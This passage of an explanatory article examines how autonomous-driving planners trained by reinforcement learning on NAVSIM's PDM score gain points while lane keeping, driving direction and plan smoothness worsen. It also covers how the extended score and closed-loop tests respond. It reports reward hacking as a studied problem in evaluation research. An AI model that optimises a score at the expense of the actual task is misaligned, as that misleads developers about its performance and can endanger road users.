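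Many of the faults came from how researchers designed the rewards. All eight teams that described their process adjusted the formula by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded particular behaviour instead of good outcomes. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

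Developers now commonly train by imitation first, which gives the better starting point Knox and colleagues suggested. The PDM score also passes their first test, because hitting another road user scores 0, while staying parked usually scores 0.583. The starting formula in NVIDIA's 2026 guide weights progress by 1 and a collision by −10. It passes if progress is measured as a share of the route, because crashing halfway earns −9.5 and staying parked earns 0. It fails if progress is measured in metres, because crashing after 500 metres earns 490.

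The PDM score does badly on the second test. Suppose a planner scores 0.583 if it stops, 0.958 if it drives on safely and 0 if it drives on and crashes. Driving on has the higher expected score as long as the chance of a crash in the next 4 seconds is below 39 per cent. The threshold is this high because the gate only lowers the score to 0, so a crash loses the planner less than 1 point.

### Higher scores with worse lane keeping

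In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a higher PDM score still means better driving after developers have optimised planners for it. They compared published versions of several planners before and after reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive and NoRD were trained on the PDM score itself, and Qwen-Drive on a version of the score with different weights and an added reward for staying close to the human driver's path.

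The table gives results for ordinary NAVSIM scenes, with scores between 0 and 1. Heading jitter is the total unevenness in how the planned direction changes, measured in radians, so a higher value means a wobblier plan.

| Planner | PDM score | Lane keeping | Driving direction | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
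| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

The first three planners gained points but got worse at lane keeping, which the PDM score does not measure. Their plans also became less smooth. They did worse on driving direction too, although Qwen-Drive's change there is too small to distinguish from chance.

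To check that the score ignores driving direction, Zhu and colleagues took trajectories that followed the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres, without changing their speed. They kept 42 pairs in which one trajectory drove the wrong way but matched the other on collisions, road-keeping, TTC and comfort, and almost exactly on progress. The wrong-way trajectories covered 8.8 metres against traffic on average, but the average score changed by only about 0.00002. The road-keeping gate does not detect the violation because the opposite lane is part of the drivable area. If driving direction had been a gate, the average score would have fallen by 0.797.

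Search can cause the same problem without further training. Zhu and colleagues ran TOAD on difficult scenes and looked at the candidate trajectory with the highest predicted score. After one round, its real PDM score had risen by 0.008, but its driving-direction score had fallen from 0.94 to 0.91. After ten rounds, the trajectory TOAD returns scored 0.931 on direction, compared with 0.906 for the candidate with the highest predicted score. This suggests that TOAD's penalty for leaving the planner's original choice gives some protection.

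### Differences that a pass mark hides

The comfort term is pass-or-fail, and only 0.14 per cent of trajectories failed it in Zhu and colleagues' tests on ordinary scenes. Almost every planner therefore received full marks for comfort, however roughly it drove within the limits.

This also leaves many ties. DiffusionDrive's newer version generates 800 candidates, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes several of them shared the highest PDM score. On average, about 147 candidates tied in those scenes. The tied paths could differ considerably in smoothness, but the score did not favour the smoothest.

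Plan-R1, a planner tested in nuPlan, shows what can happen to a term with a pass mark during training. Its reward is

Reward = gates × (5 × TTC + 2 × comfort + 2 × speed limit + progress) ÷ 10

where the gates penalise collisions and leaving the road. After training, its closed-loop score in reactive traffic rose from 0.810 to 0.877. It stayed on the road more often, made more progress and kept to the speed limit better. Its average peak forward jerk rose from 0.85 to 1.05 metres per second cubed, while the share of runs that passed the comfort term fell only from 99.6 to 98.7 per cent.

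The increase in jerk is real but probably minor for passengers, since the new average is about a quarter of NAVSIM's limit of 4.13. It is a reasonable trade-off for staying on the road more often. The pass mark is a bigger concern when the limit is loose, as with a TTC threshold of 0.95 seconds at high speed.

Replacing the pass mark with a continuous comfort score does not solve the problem by itself. Zhu and colleagues tried three replacements, and the newer DiffusionDrive still outscored the older model, keeping 65 to 98 per cent of its original lead. All three replacements measured comfort after the simulated controller had smoothed the plan.

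### Planned motion and actual motion

NAVSIM scores the path its simulated controller drives, not the path the planner outputs. If the controller smooths out a rough plan, the planner loses no points for the roughness.

After training, ReCogDrive-2B's average peak planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the simulated car's peak forward acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. The average maximum distance between the planned and driven paths also grew, from 0.58 to 0.89 metres.

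Zhu and colleagues then edited the plans directly. Smoothing DiffusionDrive's positions removed at least 70 per cent of the heading jitter but changed the average PDM score by less than 0.01. They also evened out the planned speeds of the trained Qwen-Drive without changing its path. This cut the largest planned change in speed by nearly half but changed the score by only 0.0002. During training, the score therefore gives these planners almost no reward for smoother plans.

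### Training gains that became losses

A rough plan matters more if the car follows it exactly. Zhu and colleagues tested this in 288 short scenes from WorldEngine, a simulator that produces new camera images as the car moves. The planner made a new plan every half second for 4 seconds. In one version a simulated controller followed each plan, and in the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly as planned and took the car's new speed from the plan.

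The table gives PDM scores before and after reinforcement learning. For TOAD, it compares the same planner without and with search.

| Planner | With a controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

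Training improved Qwen-Drive and both sizes of ReCogDrive when a controller drove the car, but made all three much worse in playback. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller, but rose from 26 to 111 in playback.

The trouble seems to come from repeated replanning. When Zhu and colleagues had the trained Qwen-Drive make one plan and follow it to the end, switching from the controller to playback changed its score by just 0.005. When it replanned in playback, most of its plans slowed the car after the first half second, but the next plan usually set a higher speed instead. On average, each new plan was about 2.2 metres per second faster than the previous plan had set for the same moment, compared with 0.6 with the controller. In one scene the car sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second in 4 seconds and left the road.

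These results do not mean that the trained Qwen-Drive would crash more often in a real car. The version with a controller is probably more realistic, because a real car does not follow its plans exactly. But the improvement depended on that controller, so a developer who changed the controller could lose the improvement. Zhu and colleagues did not establish which part of the rough plans caused the reversal.

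The paper is a preprint, and all the tests were run in simulation. The WorldEngine scenes last only 4 seconds and come from situations where another planner had failed, so they do not represent ordinary driving. In the main comparison, other vehicles followed fixed recordings, though earlier playback runs with reactive traffic showed the same losses for all three planners.

### NoRD, the counterexample

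After training on the PDM score, NoRD improved with both the controller and playback. In ordinary scenes, it also got better at keeping its lane and driving in the right direction, and its plans became smoother. Optimising a flawed score therefore doesn't always damage behaviour that the score leaves out.

One possible reason is that NoRD chooses from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving. Reinforcement learning can change how often it selects each one but can't produce a wobbly new path. Another is that NoRD had more obvious mistakes to correct. Even after training, its PDM score was 0.846, below ReCogDrive-2B's 0.863 before reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues did not test either explanation separately.

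NoRD's results also show that the progress score can rise without the vehicle planning to travel further. NAVSIM gives no progress points to a trajectory that hits another road user or leaves the road. The share of NoRD's trajectories that avoided both rose from 81.7 to 92.3 per cent, while average progress among those trajectories hardly changed. Its progress score rose because it drove more safely, even though its plans were slightly slower and shorter.

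A fixed set of trajectories may not include the best response to an unusual scene. The trained NoRD scored lower than the other trained planners with the controller, but in playback it scored higher than all of them except the planner using TOAD.

### Does the extended PDM score fix this?

The extended PDM score makes driving direction a gate and adds lane keeping, so it covers two of the behaviours that got worse. When Zhu and colleagues used it to rescore the same trajectories, ReCogDrive-2B's gain from training shrank from 0.042 to 0.019. DiffusionDrive's fell from 0.029 to 0.003, which is too small to distinguish from zero. ReCogDrive-2B's overall score still rose while its lane keeping got worse, because lane keeping has only 2 of the 16 units of weight.

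The official test for the extended score is stricter than rescoring. It adds thousands of synthetic scenes in which the car starts from a different position, and the planner must make new plans for them. On this test, scores changed after training by −0.008 for both sizes of ReCogDrive and +0.003 for Qwen-Drive, none of them distinguishable from zero. NoRD still improved, from 0.178 to 0.257. It was also the only one of these planners whose gain had not disappeared in playback.

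The extended score also includes a term that compares the simulated motion from successive plans, which should reveal when a planner keeps changing its plan. Qwen-Drive passed this term in 81 per cent of the original scenes before training and 34 per cent afterwards. Ye and colleagues report a pass rate of only 27 per cent for ReCogDrive in ordinary scenes, compared with 90 per cent for human drivers. ReCogDrive still scored 82.7 out of 100 overall, because failing the term every time removes at most an eighth of the score.

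These results show that the extended score is a better check on planners trained on the original score, but it may become a worse check once planners train on it. TOAD provides some encouraging evidence. When its search used the extended score, which includes driving direction, compliance with driving direction rose slightly instead of falling. However, the two TOAD versions also used different networks and weights, so the new driving-direction gate may not be the only reason.

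Adding direction to the target can protect direction, but it does not protect behaviour that the target still omits, such as keeping a safe time headway.

### How well scores predict closed-loop driving

A score with known faults can still put planners in roughly the right order. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for eight planners tested on both the original NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in which other vehicles react to the car. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90, where 1 means the same order. An older measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, had no reliable correlation with closed-loop results in a separate set of seven planners.

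Progress was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.59 for TTC and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. But the progress term partly reflects safety, because a collision or road departure removes the progress points. The eight planners also had similar collision scores, between 97.8 and 99.5, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to measure. The higher correlation for progress therefore does not mean that progress matters more than safety.

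A planner's rank can depend on the benchmark. SafeDrive had the best scores for collisions, road-keeping and TTC, and ranked third on the PDM score, but came fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. However, they say the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so excessive caution may not be the full explanation.

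Eight planners are too few to settle the question. They used different networks, sensors and training data, and Wang and colleagues note that the same planner's Bench2Drive score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

A correlation between planners also doesn't mean that raising one planner's score will make it drive better. A capable network may do well in both tests because it detects other road users accurately, but further training may raise only its score. Zhu and colleagues cite the WorldEngine technical report as further evidence that gains from training on single plans do not always carry over to closed-loop driving. But Xu and colleagues report that TOAD also improved its strongest planner in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic images.

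To tell whether training has helped, developers need to compare the same planner before and after in closed-loop tests, preferably with more than one controller. Zhu and colleagues also recommend publishing the measurements behind each pass-or-fail term. A developer could then see if a planner had gained points by leaving less room or steering less steadily, and decide whether the extra progress justified the change.
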